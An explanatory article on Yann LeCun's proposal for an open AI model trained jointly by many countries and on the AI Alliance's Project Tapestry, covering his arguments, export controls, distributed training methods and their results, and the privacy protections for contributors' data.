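# Yann LeCun's Proposal for an Open AI Model Trained by Many Countries

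## What LeCun proposes and why

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposes that countries, universities and companies jointly train one large AI model that anyone may use and adapt. Each participant would train it using its own data and computers, and would share only what the model learned. LeCun presented the idea of a jointly trained open model to the UN Security Council in December 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Since April 2026 he has advised Project Tapestry, an attempt to build such a model. The project is run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI. Critics of the plan, or of open models in general, doubt that such a model could match those of the leading companies, that contributors would keep control of their data and culture, and that a powerful model should be released to everyone.

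### Models, weights and data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it does. Training is the process of adjusting these weights. As LeCun explained in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, developers show the model a piece of text and have it assign a probability to every word that might come next. They then adjust the weights to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeat this across an enormous amount of text. LeCun put the total at about 10 trillion word pieces, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

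A foundation model is a large model trained in this way on broad data. Others can then adapt it to a task, a language or a set of values by fine-tuning it, which means training it further with far less data and computing. In one of LeCun's examples, the founder of the Indian software company Infosys was paying to fine-tune Meta's model Llama 2 to speak all 22 of India's official languages.

That project was possible because Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its weights. LeCun usually calls such models "open source", a term that purists reserve for more complete releases. Meta kept Llama 2's training data closed, as Fast Company Middle East noted when the model was released. The difference matters because a country that downloads finished weights can adapt the model but had no say in what went into it.

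Data sovereignty is a country's or institution's control over where its data is held, who sees it and how it is used. Federated learning is meant to protect that control. Participants keep their data, train copies of a shared model on it locally, and send out only the changes in the weights to be combined.

### The proposal to the Security Council

LeCun gave the fullest early statement of the plan to the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024 (*9821st meeting*, verbatim record). He said that AI systems would eventually hold all human knowledge, so developers must train foundation models on cultural material from the whole world, in all languages. He added that there must be enough fine-tuned systems built on these models to represent every culture and value system.

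He said this requires foundation models to be free and open source, and their training to be collaborative, spread over data centres around the world. He wanted governments to cooperate to collect cultural material, provide AI supercomputers in several regions and agree on a way of training a "free and open universal foundation model" across them. He also wanted them to unify their regulations so that no rule hinders the development or release of open models.

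LeCun's plan now centres on a promise that the data will stay with its owners, but he did not make that promise to the Council. His first request even seems slightly at odds with it, because an international effort to collect cultural material sounds like a common archive.

### From crowd-sourcing to Project Tapestry

The oldest element of the proposal is crowd-sourcing. In a post from about November 2023, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, LeCun wrote that AI infrastructure models must be open source and that their training and fine-tuning must be crowd-sourced. Around the turn of the year, he predicted in another post, also kept on Hugging Face, that open models would wipe out closed ones as Wikipedia wiped out commercial encyclopedias, because volunteers can serve more languages and interests than any firm. In *Objective-Driven AI*,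 a lecture at Harvard that March, LeCun (2024) repeated the demand and added that linguistic, cultural and interest groups would fine-tune common base models. It is unclear from these statements where the data would be held, since crowd-sourcing can involve publishing contributions, as it does on Wikipedia.

LeCun's earliest traceable statement that the data would stay where it is dates from three weeks before the UN speech. Gupta (2024), in *Local Computing Infra Key to AI's Future*, reported on 29 November that LeCun, speaking on an Indian podcast, expected globally dispersed training to produce models trained on the world's data without anyone copying that data. That report paraphrases him, but he made the point explicitly in Geneva in July 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that each country or region would supply computing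 and data but "will preserve its own data", and that participants would exchange vectors of parameters instead. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026) quoted him making the same case under the name federated learning, saying the resulting model would perform as if it had been trained on all the data together.

By then he had left Meta. He told the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, of his decision in November 2025 and gave reasons related to research. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, an account of his talk at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up on language models because it believed scale would deliver human-level AI. LeCun rejects that belief. Separately, he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role in the joint model, "but that didn't quite fly", as he recalled in a keynote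 at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026. He added that his message to the Security Council had not gone very far either. A transcript of the keynote appears in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

In April 2026 the AI Alliance, which has more than 200 member organisations, announced Project Tapestry, a platform on which institutions and nations would train a shared base model together. Each could then build a sovereign derivative, a version it adapts, owns and controls. A board drawn from the major contributors is to govern the project. Christopher Nguyen, head of the company Aitomatic, is its chief architect, and LeCun is chief science advisor to both the Alliance and the project. About 30 people came to the first planning workshop in Paris in May, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). LeCun told the UN audience that they came from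 several EU countries, Switzerland, Britain, the Emirates, India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and Korea, and that IBM and the main chip makers took part.

In 2024 LeCun proposed to the Council that governments and industry guarantee a worldwide network of supercomputers before training began. Under his 2026 plan, participants use their own machines, and anyone with the expertise can sign up through a public code repository without official permission. He still wants political support, but as a way to speed up the work. The change makes the project much easier to start, though it leaves open who will pay for the computing if the participants' machines prove too few.

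LeCun's main job is chairing AMI Labs, a company he founded when he left Meta. It has reportedly raised $1 billion in early funding and builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he said in the June keynote that many countries may have lost the race to build them. So he is asking countries to pool their efforts on a technology he expects to be surpassed. His proposal is compatible with this view, because an assistant can dominate the information people get without being very intelligent. He also sees room for international collaboration on the next generation of systems.

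### The argument

Over these talks the reasoning has stayed much the same. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. AI assistants will mediate most of the information that people receive.
2. Every assistant is biased.
3. People therefore need many different assistants, as they need a diverse press.
4. Most countries cannot build a top model alone.
5. They will contribute data to a joint model only if they keep control of it.
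6. A model trained on all that data, much of it private, could beat the closed models.

LeCun's opening premise is a forecast. To support it, he observes that people already ask an assistant questions they once took to a primary source or a library, and he expects that smart glasses will soon make an assistant available all day. He gives no figures, but the forecast only requires an existing habit to spread.

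LeCun told Fridman that bias is in the eye of the beholder. Some facts are indisputable, but on much else people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so no single answer can seem neutral to all of them, however well the system is engineered. He and Fridman were discussing Google's Gemini, whose makers had tried to correct for bias and ended up with historically false pictures that offended a different set of users. If LeCun is right, a better-behaved assistant from the same few companies would not help.

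LeCun then compares AI assistants to the press. Democracies protect the existence of many newspapers rather than trying to produce a single unbiased one. Fridman worried that having a model for every political camp might drive people further apart. LeCun replied that all the models could share a minimum set of guardrails on which everyone agrees, with each community adding its own. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because rival newspapers have separate newsrooms, while the assistants in LeCun's plan would all be built from one base model. How diverse they would be depends on how deeply fine-tuning can change a model's outlook, which cultural tests would have to measure.

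So far, the argument supports any good open-weight model, whoever made it, since any such model would let people build many assistants. In 2024 LeCun presented Llama as such a model. The case for training a model *jointly* rests on the remaining premises and on the AI Alliance's complaint, on its *Project Tapestry* page, that most of the world downloads finished open-weight models while a few companies still choose the data and the design.

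It is hard to dispute that most countries cannot build a top model alone today. LeCun says that a number of countries have produced language models that are good but not great. Talent seems to be the smaller obstacle. He told the Geneva audience that 13 people built the first Llama, 12 of them in Paris, but that Llama 2 took a big team spread over several cities. In Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), Manabendra Saharia, who builds models of India's terrain and climate at IIT Delhi, says that competing at the frontier and fine-tuning other people's models are not a country's only options, since it can also train specialised foundation models of its own. He is discussing Indian policy, not LeCun's plan, but his remark suggests that some possible partners have other good uses for their computers.

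LeCun says that countries want sovereignty and will not share their data unless they get something out of it. At least one Tapestry participant, the government-funded Indian initiative BharatGen, has expressed a similar view. Its founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra that the goal is for India to bring its own data, models and values and to retain what it builds. Keeping data at home does not make a country fully independent, however. The CFA Institute, commenting on LeCun's version of federated learning, pointed out that participants would still need domestic cloud capacity, reliable energy, sustained investment and someone they all trust to coordinate the training.

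LeCun's argument depends on whether the joint model can be the best available. He concedes that people will use whichever system is best, and the Tapestry workshop adopted the same view as its thesis, that there is no meaningful sovereignty without performance at the frontier. A second-best joint model would protect nobody's culture, because few people would use it. LeCun thinks the joint model could be the best because a great deal of valuable data is private and no company can train on it.

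Such data exists. Shaastra describes a dish that the Ho people of eastern India make from flowers they call *hari ba*. An AI model asked for the recipe treats the name as a misspelling and explains how to stir-fry vegetables. Karya, an Indian data company, has now documented the recipe with a Ho cook, along with much else that was never online. A model trained on material like this would contain knowledge that its rivals lack, but it might not be better overall. LeCun himself says language models are inventive in only two fields, programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. Recipes and court records from many countries would do little to improve a model in those fields, where the leading companies compete hardest. So far Tapestry has shown, in a first result announced in the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026), that organisations in three countries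 can train models together without moving their data.

### Does infrastructure always become open?

History also gives LeCun confidence. He told the Security Council that infrastructure software platforms "always end up being open-source". In the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems, Hewlett Packard and Dell. A few years later ordinary hardware running free software had replaced them. Mobile networks also moved to open software, he says, and most phones now run an open operating system. Buyers wanted software that was cheaper, more secure and easier to move between machines.

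The server story is broadly right about operating systems, since Linux, which is free, displaced Sun's. But Dell and Hewlett Packard did well selling the ordinary hardware. Describing mobile networks as "entirely open-source" is an overstatement, because Ericsson and Nokia sell proprietary network software, even where it runs on Linux. Other platforms have stayed closed for decades, including Microsoft's Windows, which still dominates desktop computers. In AI, most developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software layer that Nvidia owns.

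In Geneva, LeCun acknowledged that iPhones and a few desktops are exceptions to the dominance of open software, but argued that they are few compared with all the servers and the computers inside cars and appliances. He is right about the number of machines, but his own argument is about who mediates people's access to information. Google's search engine is closed, though it runs on Linux servers. That open software did not stop Google from becoming the place where most of the world looks things up, and an AI assistant is more like a search engine than a server's operating system.

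His forecast has softened considerably from "always". In Geneva, he described one or two dominant open platforms alongside two or three proprietary ones serving niches.

Foundation models also differ from Linux in who pays. Linux grows by small contributions and survives when any one contributor leaves, but a foundation model needs a very expensive training run for each new generation. In 2024, Fridman asked LeCun how Meta could afford to give its models away. LeCun answered that Meta earns its money from advertising and business customers, has to build the models for them anyway, and loses nothing by letting others have them. The results seemed to support his answer, as users had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it by the time of the UN speech.

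Meta then stepped back, and at the RAISE Summit LeCun described Llama as fading and said he saw no credible provider of open AI platforms left in the West. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They're all Chinese." This is a problem for the historical claim, because Llama had the users, the derived models and the business rationale, and one company's change of direction was still enough to end its lead. Chinese firms still release open models, but these platforms also depend on the firms' continued goodwill. Sashikumaar Ganesan, who is building a scientific model in Bangalore, expects firms that release open models to stop sharing them once they have gathered enough data and feedback.

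Meta's retreat from open models is LeCun's best argument for the joint model. While Llama was strong, a country that wanted its own assistant could wait for the next release. Now that there is nobody in the West to wait for, a model that belongs to many contributors starts to look more like a way to secure supply than an ideal. LeCun's claim that the open outcome is inevitable is hard to reconcile with his claim that it needs a new international effort, unless he expects that effort to bring it about.

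### The American order of June 2026

A month before the RAISE talk, the United States showed how quickly access to a closed model can end. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5's launch. By several accounts, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, this was the first export control to target specific AI models.

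*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the order after a review. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that access began to return the next day. The controls were already gone when LeCun cited them in Paris in July, but his point still holds, since a government that has cut off a model once can do it again. The scare also led developers and policy analysts in India to rush to call for independent AI, Shaastra reports.

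The episode supports a slightly narrower conclusion than the one LeCun draws. He warned in the same talk that a political decision could also restrict the Chinese open models overnight. Such a decision could stop future releases, but it could not disable copies that people have already downloaded, which is the main practical advantage of open weights over a service like Anthropic's. A country worried about a repeat of the June episode could protect itself for a while by storing a good open-weight model. It would need a joint project only to keep up with newer models.

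Washington's newer restrictions apply to hardware, not to foreign access to American models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on the use of advanced chips and servers from abroad, in force since 19 November. These may still affect LeCun's plan. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a university or ministry in one of those countries wanted to join the training with new machines of its own, the exporter would probably need an American licence first.

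## Can scattered data centres train a competitive model?

The chips that train a leading model usually sit in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them, because they exchange results after every small step of training. LeCun's plan would spread the chips over several continents and connect them through the ordinary internet. Project Tapestry calls this consortium training. The AI Alliance (2026) explains that the method uses techniques from federated learning but involves dozens of large institutions, such as national laboratories, whereas earlier systems used millions of phones.

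### One round of consortium training

A coordinating centre sends the current shared base model to every node. Each node trains its copy on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps. In each step, the node runs a batch of text through the model and then adjusts the weights once. After the last step, the node subtracts its starting weights from its new ones and sends the difference, called the weight update, to the centre. The centre merges the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. In *Consortium Training*, IBM's Dean Wampler (2026) compares this cycle to the way phones get better at recognising their owners' faces while the photographs stay on the phone.

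The simplest merge rule is:

new weights = old weights + weighted average of the updates

Suppose two nodes receive a model in which one weight is 1.0. Training at the first node raises it by 0.4, and training at the second lowers it by 0.2. If the nodes count equally, the average update is +0.1 and the new weight is 1.1. If the first node counts three times as much, perhaps because it has three times the data, the average is (3 × 0.4 − 0.2) / 4 = +0.25 and the new weight is 1.25. Whoever sets those shares therefore has some control over the model. There is also a technical difficulty, because updates in opposite directions partly cancel.

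Tapestry builds on DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. DiLoCo also averages the updates, but it carries over some of the movement from earlier merges. In simplified form:

momentum = 0.9 × previous momentum + average update

new weights = old weights + outer learning rate × momentum

If the average update is +0.1 in two successive rounds, the momentum grows from 0.1 to 0.19. A change that recurs therefore grows, while one that reverses from round to round shrinks. The outer learning rate sets how far the shared model moves at each merge.

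Merges have to be rare because sending the weights takes so long. As an illustration, a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and an uncompressed update is just as large. Sending that over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes each way, so each merge takes about 37 minutes. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the nodes merge after every step, the chips compute less than 0.5% of the time, and a run of 100,000 steps takes about seven years. If the nodes merge after every 500 steps, the chips compute for 83 minutes between merges, or 69% of the time, and the same run takes about 17 days.

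*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same trade-off for a model with 405 billion weights. To keep the chips computing half the time, sites would need a link of 126.5 gigabits per second if they merged at every step, but only 0.7 gigabits per second if they merged every 300 steps, which a university could manage.

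### Does it match training in one place?

The AI Alliance says advances in distributed training have shown that it can match ordinary training. The best evidence is a study by Charles and colleagues at Google. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion weights, by the ordinary method and with DiLoCo, using the same amount of text for both. In the DiLoCo runs, they trained up to eight copies of the model separately and merged them every 30 steps. They then measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

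At 10 billion weights, training with two copies ended with a loss 0.19% lower than ordinary training, and four copies with a loss 0.29% higher. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher in the smallest model but 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion weights. According to the study's curve for how loss falls with size, making a model a tenth smaller would also raise its loss by about 1.1%. That seems a modest drawback for a method that doesn't need a single giant data centre.

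Tapestry's plan, however, calls for dozens of nodes. In one of the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted, loss grows with the number of copies M as M^0.0116, so going from one copy to 32 would raise it by about 4%. This probably overstates the penalty for large models, because the increase they measured with four copies of a 10-billion-weight model was less than a third of what the formula gives. The merge schedule is more of a worry, because loss rose as merges became rarer, though less so in larger models. Tapestry's plan is to merge every "hundreds or thousands" of steps, and much of that range is beyond what the researchers tested, since they tried nothing rarer than one merge every 300 steps.

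It may not need to go that far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest decentralised training run, which produced a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each merge. Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. They could merge this often because each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the remainder for later rounds. In the example above, the same compression would cut the upload from 19 minutes to about 15 seconds.

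Lidin and colleagues compared their model with earlier decentralised models and with two trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens (word pieces) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
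| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 after training on little more than half as much text, but Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is no longer competitive. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, the Covenant run took about 5 × 10^23 operations. By the same rule, Meta used about 80 times as many for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The method works at a scale that was respectable three years ago, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale used today.

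*Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run on much less powerful equipment, in which 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights. Training was 63% as efficient as in a data centre, and the model came close to the quality of a reference model trained in one place. Each contributor held only part of the model, whereas every Tapestry node must be able to train all of it, so the result is weak evidence about Tapestry's design. It does suggest that the problem of slow and unreliable connections can be solved.

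### When the nodes' data differ

None of these experiments tested the condition that matters most to LeCun, in which each participant trains on data the others can't see. The copies in the Google study all drew on one collection of web text, and the Covenant participants downloaded their portions from a common store. Each Tapestry node would keep its own data, such as Hindi court records or Vietnamese industrial data. Their updates would then differ far more than they do when everyone trains on random samples of the same web text.

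Lidin and colleagues also used a safeguard that depends on shared data. Before each merge, an automatic validator checked whether a participant's update improved predictions on the text assigned to that participant, and rejected updates that looked copied or careless. A coordinator who cannot see a participant's private data can test the update only on other data, where an honest update from an unusual source might well look useless.

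Flower Labs, a Tapestry partner, builds federated learning software. Flower (2025) introduced Photon, its system for training language models across institutions, and acknowledged that earlier low-bandwidth methods had struggled to match the speed and accuracy of training in one place. Vocabulary is one obstacle. A language model splits text into pieces from a fixed list, and a list shared by very different languages fits each of them poorly. Flower (2025) proposed a method called DEPT, in which each data source keeps its own list and the weights that represent its entries, and the nodes merge only the rest of the model. This could help Tapestry, but its participants would then share only part of the base model.

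Averaging can also fail outright. Wang, Ye and Yin note in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* that when fine-tuned models have drifted far apart, simple averages of them often collapse, with weaker and less varied internal signals than the originals had. They were studying the merging of finished models, whereas Tapestry's nodes return to the same weights at the start of every round, which limits the drift. The nodes can still drift further apart the longer a round lasts, so the project has to weigh the overhead of frequent merges against the risk of bad ones.

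### Milestone Zero

Tapestry's first experiments ran into this choice. In Milestone Zero, which the project completed on 1 September 2026, four sites (BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia) trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. According to the AI Alliance, halving the number of merges while holding the total training constant made the result "about a third worse".

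That result is much worse than the Google study would suggest. The two are hard to compare because the project's summary does not give the size of the models or name the measure that got worse. A third more loss would be very serious, though a third less improvement on some test might not be. Differences between the sites' data may have caused the drop, or the models may have been small, since Charles and colleagues found that infrequent merging harms small models more. The finding is still evidence against assuming that a consortium can merge every thousand steps without making the model worse.

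Unequal hardware also caused problems. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first, having trained mostly alone and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. A node could wait for slower partners, but its expensive chips would then sit idle, which a ministry that paid for them might not accept. The third finding was more encouraging. When a partner dropped off the network, the other site continued from the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit.

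In Milestone Zero, four sites in three countries trained models together, but this did not establish that cooperating produces a better model than a site could train alone. To test that, the project would have to train the same model three ways and compare the results: on all the data in one place, by consortium training, and at each site alone. The comparison would also directly test LeCun's claim that the joint model would perform as if it had been trained on all the data together. It could use public data divided by language, so no site would have to share private data. Milestone One, due to run from September to November 2026, has the published aims of moving from two nodes to many and finding a merge schedule for sites with very different hardware, but not of making this comparison. As of 5 November, the AI Alliance blog had no new training results.

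### Could private data make up the difference?

Even if the technical problems are solved, the joint model would have to compete with existing models. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the best closed models by only months. Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, according to the ATOM Report, which tracks about 1,500 open models and is cited in MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026). In September 2026 Xiaomi released an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Linford's *Xiaomi opens the frontier as transparency becomes the floor* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on agent tasks, which involve many steps.

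If Xiaomi is right, an open model can be good, which helps LeCun's case. But Tapestry would then have to beat a model that a single company built and that countries can already download for free.

His answer is private data. In its account of its June 2026 meeting in New York, the AI Alliance cites an estimate that developers could use up the world's public text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Developers have all trained their models on roughly the same web text, the argument goes, so the next gains will come from data that is not on the web. Michitaka Tsuda, who works on data sharing in Japan, told the AI Alliance workshop in Paris that much of the most valuable data is held by organisations that often cannot move it for legal or commercial reasons. If several dozen such organisations let a consortium train a model on their records without moving the data, no competitor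 could copy the combined collection.

Some evidence suggests that large national collections are possible. India's Department of Science and Technology reports that BharatGen trained an early text model, Param-1, on 7.5 trillion tokens, more than a third of them Indian content. That is more than 2.5 trillion Indian tokens, over twice the text in the whole Covenant run. Yet Analytics India Magazine reports that India is short of the kind of large, high-quality datasets used to train the first Western language models. Much of the private data in LeCun's argument may therefore need years of digitising and cleaning before anyone can train on it.

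Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a Tapestry partner that builds privacy software, has offered what may be the best reason to doubt that the data has to go into a joint model. Falcon told the New York meeting that the world holds about 180 zettabytes of digital data and that today's training sets are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison, but advised leaving that data out of the model and letting an AI system consult it when a user asks a question. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 Indonesian news organisations. If it works well, a country could connect its archives to Xiaomi's model, or any other, and get much of the benefit without a consortium. Training on the archives would still be better for things a model cannot look up, such as fluency in a language, but that is a narrower advantage than the one LeCun has in mind.

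It is also unclear whether the leading companies are competing on how much text they have. Xiaomi broadcast part of its model's training live, and that part was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. This kind of training depends more on good tasks and reliable ways of scoring them than on archives. A consortium could supply some of these from its members' hospitals and factories, and the Alliance does ask contributors for evaluation data and environments as well as text. But the consortium would have to learn how to use them, and the companies have a head start of several years.

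### Money, people and the roadmap

The Alliance's reference document puts the entry cost of centralised frontier training at more than $200 million. BharatGen, the partner with the clearest national backing, has a government grant of ₹988 crore ($112 million) for a whole family of models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. On paper, two or three partners with that much funding could cover the cost together, but their money also has to pay for their own national models, and combining their chips helps only to the extent that merging preserves what each node has learned.

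A larger model would be harder to train this way. If the consortium wanted one as large as Xiaomi's, each uncompressed update would be 2 terabytes, and every node would need enough hardware to train a trillion weights by itself. Many universities that could easily contribute to a small model would drop out. Skilled people are scarce too. Rishi Bal of BharatGen told Analytics India Magazine that the team needs talent before it can build its larger model, and that it had set aside 12 months to build a research community. Anthony Annunziata, who leads the Alliance's work from IBM, was more optimistic in Paris. He argued that the institutions in the room already had significant data, computing, talent and funding, and mainly lacked a way to organise them.

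Large companies could use the same distributed training methods as the consortium. Google developed one of them, DiLoCo, and a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research was still working on it in April 2026 (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Any improvement that lets Tapestry's scattered sites work together also lets a rich company combine its own data centres, which have better connections and a single owner.

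Tapestry's roadmap is fairly cautious. The project planned a first version of the training platform for September 2026 and a small model, trained from scratch, by the end of the year. Early use in industry and government would follow in the first half of 2027, along with larger training runs. The project would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it had passed unspecified thresholds for computing, data and capital. By then the leading models will have improved, probably by more than the few months of progress that now separate open models from closed ones. The computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, which helps latecomers, but it falls for the leaders as well.

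A cheaper option is to start from an existing open-weight model. The AI Alliance says on its technical website that the group in charge of the base model may do this, then move to one of the consortium's own models when it has enough computing, data and experience. Starting from a model like Xiaomi's would put Tapestry near the frontier from the start, and the members' data might then make it the best available in their own languages and fields. This seems the most realistic way to produce a model that people would choose to use. But most of the model's ability would still come from data and design decisions that the members had no part in, which is the situation Tapestry was set up to end.

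## Would contributors keep control of their data and culture?

LeCun's plan depends on private data, whose owners will only take part if they keep control of it. Keeping the data on the owners' machines does not guarantee that its contents stay secret, or that the owners have a say in how people use what a model learned from it.

At the launch in April 2026, the AI Alliance said that no raw training data would leave a participant's node, regardless of any agreement between the parties. Milestone Zero followed this rule, but the project now offers looser arrangements too. According to the AI Alliance, participants can contribute data privately to a core corpus for training the base model and hold back only the sensitive part. The Paris workshop also discussed data that the consortium may train on but not redistribute, and data that goes only into a sovereign derivative the consortium never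 sees. A ministry that puts records into the core corpus would be relying on an agreement with the centre, though the AI Alliance had promised at the launch that this would be unnecessary.

### What an update can reveal

A node's update contains no text, but it can reveal some of the text it was computed from. In many language models, each word in the vocabulary has its own input weights, which change only when that word occurs in the training data. If a node trained for a single step on the text of one letter, the changed weights would show which words the letter contained. The AI Alliance cites a 2019 study in which Zhu and colleagues went much further, reconstructing training examples from gradients, the adjustments computed in one step. It also cites a 2020 study in which Geiping and colleagues improved the method.

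The Alliance argues that Tapestry's updates are safer because each one sums hundreds or thousands of training steps, so any one example leaves a fainter trace. This is reasonable up to a point. After a thousand steps on millions of words, nearly every word's weights have changed, so someone could learn little about the data from a list of which ones changed.

Long rounds create a different risk, however. The coordinator already has the old shared model, so it can add a node's update to get the node's complete locally trained model, then question that model like any chatbot. Language models memorise some passages, especially ones that recur in the training data, and sometimes repeat them word for word. Once the merged model is public, anyone can look for such passages in it. At the New York meeting, Wampler named memorisation of private data as one of the hard problems, according to the AI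 Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*.

Current guidance calls for more protection than local storage alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, an informational draft from July 2026 covering companies that learn from several customers' separate data, also requires secure aggregation and differential privacy. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* advises teams to test, before releasing a model, whether an attacker could tell that a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer hospital, knowing that a patient's record was included could reveal the patient's diagnosis. Tapestry's listed findings from Milestone Zero do not include such a test.

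### Two defences and what they cost

Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that nobody can be sure whether any one data point was used, as AIhub's *On Privacy and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2023) explains. Formally, take any two datasets that differ in one data point, and any set S of possible results. The guarantee is:

Pr(result from the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from the second is in S) + δ

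If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, one data point can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Developers achieve the guarantee by limiting how far each example can move the weights and then adding noise to hide its remaining influence.

The noise makes the model less accurate, especially about rare knowledge. Suppose the Ho recipe for *hari ba* appears in only one document. Under a strong guarantee for every document, the model must behave almost as it would have without that document, so it cannot reliably learn the recipe. A community willing to publish a recipe can leave it outside the guarantee, but LeCun expects the joint model's advantage to come from data that people will not publish.

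The guarantee also depends on what counts as one data point. According to AIhub, systems spanning many devices commonly protect each participant's whole contribution. Averaging divides the noise by the number of participants, so hiding one node's contribution among 30 would leave over 30,000 times as much noise in the merged update as hiding one phone's among a million. Tapestry could realistically use the guarantee to protect a single patient in a hospital's records, but probably not the general contents of a national archive.

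Secure aggregation hides each update from the coordinator. In a common version, pairs of nodes agree on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose one node has an update of +0.4, another has −0.2, and they privately agree on the number 7.3. The first adds it and sends 7.7, while the second subtracts it and sends −7.5. The coordinator adds the two messages and gets the correct total, +0.2, without learning either update. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a related method in which each participant splits its update into shares that are meaningless on their own.

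Secure aggregation works poorly in small groups. With two nodes, which is how Tapestry began, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's. The random numbers also fill every position in the update, so a node can no longer send only its largest changes, as the Covenant participants did to save time. Nor does it prevent the finished model from memorising training data.

Other techniques have drawbacks too. *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI* (2025), from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, says that added noise and secure hardware offer questionable guarantees, have limited use or are hard to scale. TII favours computing on encrypted data, which avoids adding noise but is still far too slow for training a large language model.

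### Reviewing updates that nobody can see

Tapestry's developers want to inspect the updates that secure aggregation would hide. According to the AI Alliance, Wampler proposed at the Paris workshop that maintainers review contributions as they do in open-source software, keep a history of them, and undo individual updates when necessary. The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a prototype that already applies a minimum quality standard and a limit on influence before it merges updates.

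A coordinator that receives only the total of +0.2 cannot do any of this. If the merged model gets worse, the coordinator cannot tell which node caused it. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* lists low-quality updates among the problems that secure aggregation does not solve.

One compromise would be to merge the updates within regional groups and review each group's total, but rejecting one bad update would then mean discarding the rest of its group's updates. Another would be to open the updates inside secure hardware that tests them and releases only the merged result. This seems better, because each update could be reviewed without the coordinator seeing it. Members would still have to agree on the tests and trust the chip makers.

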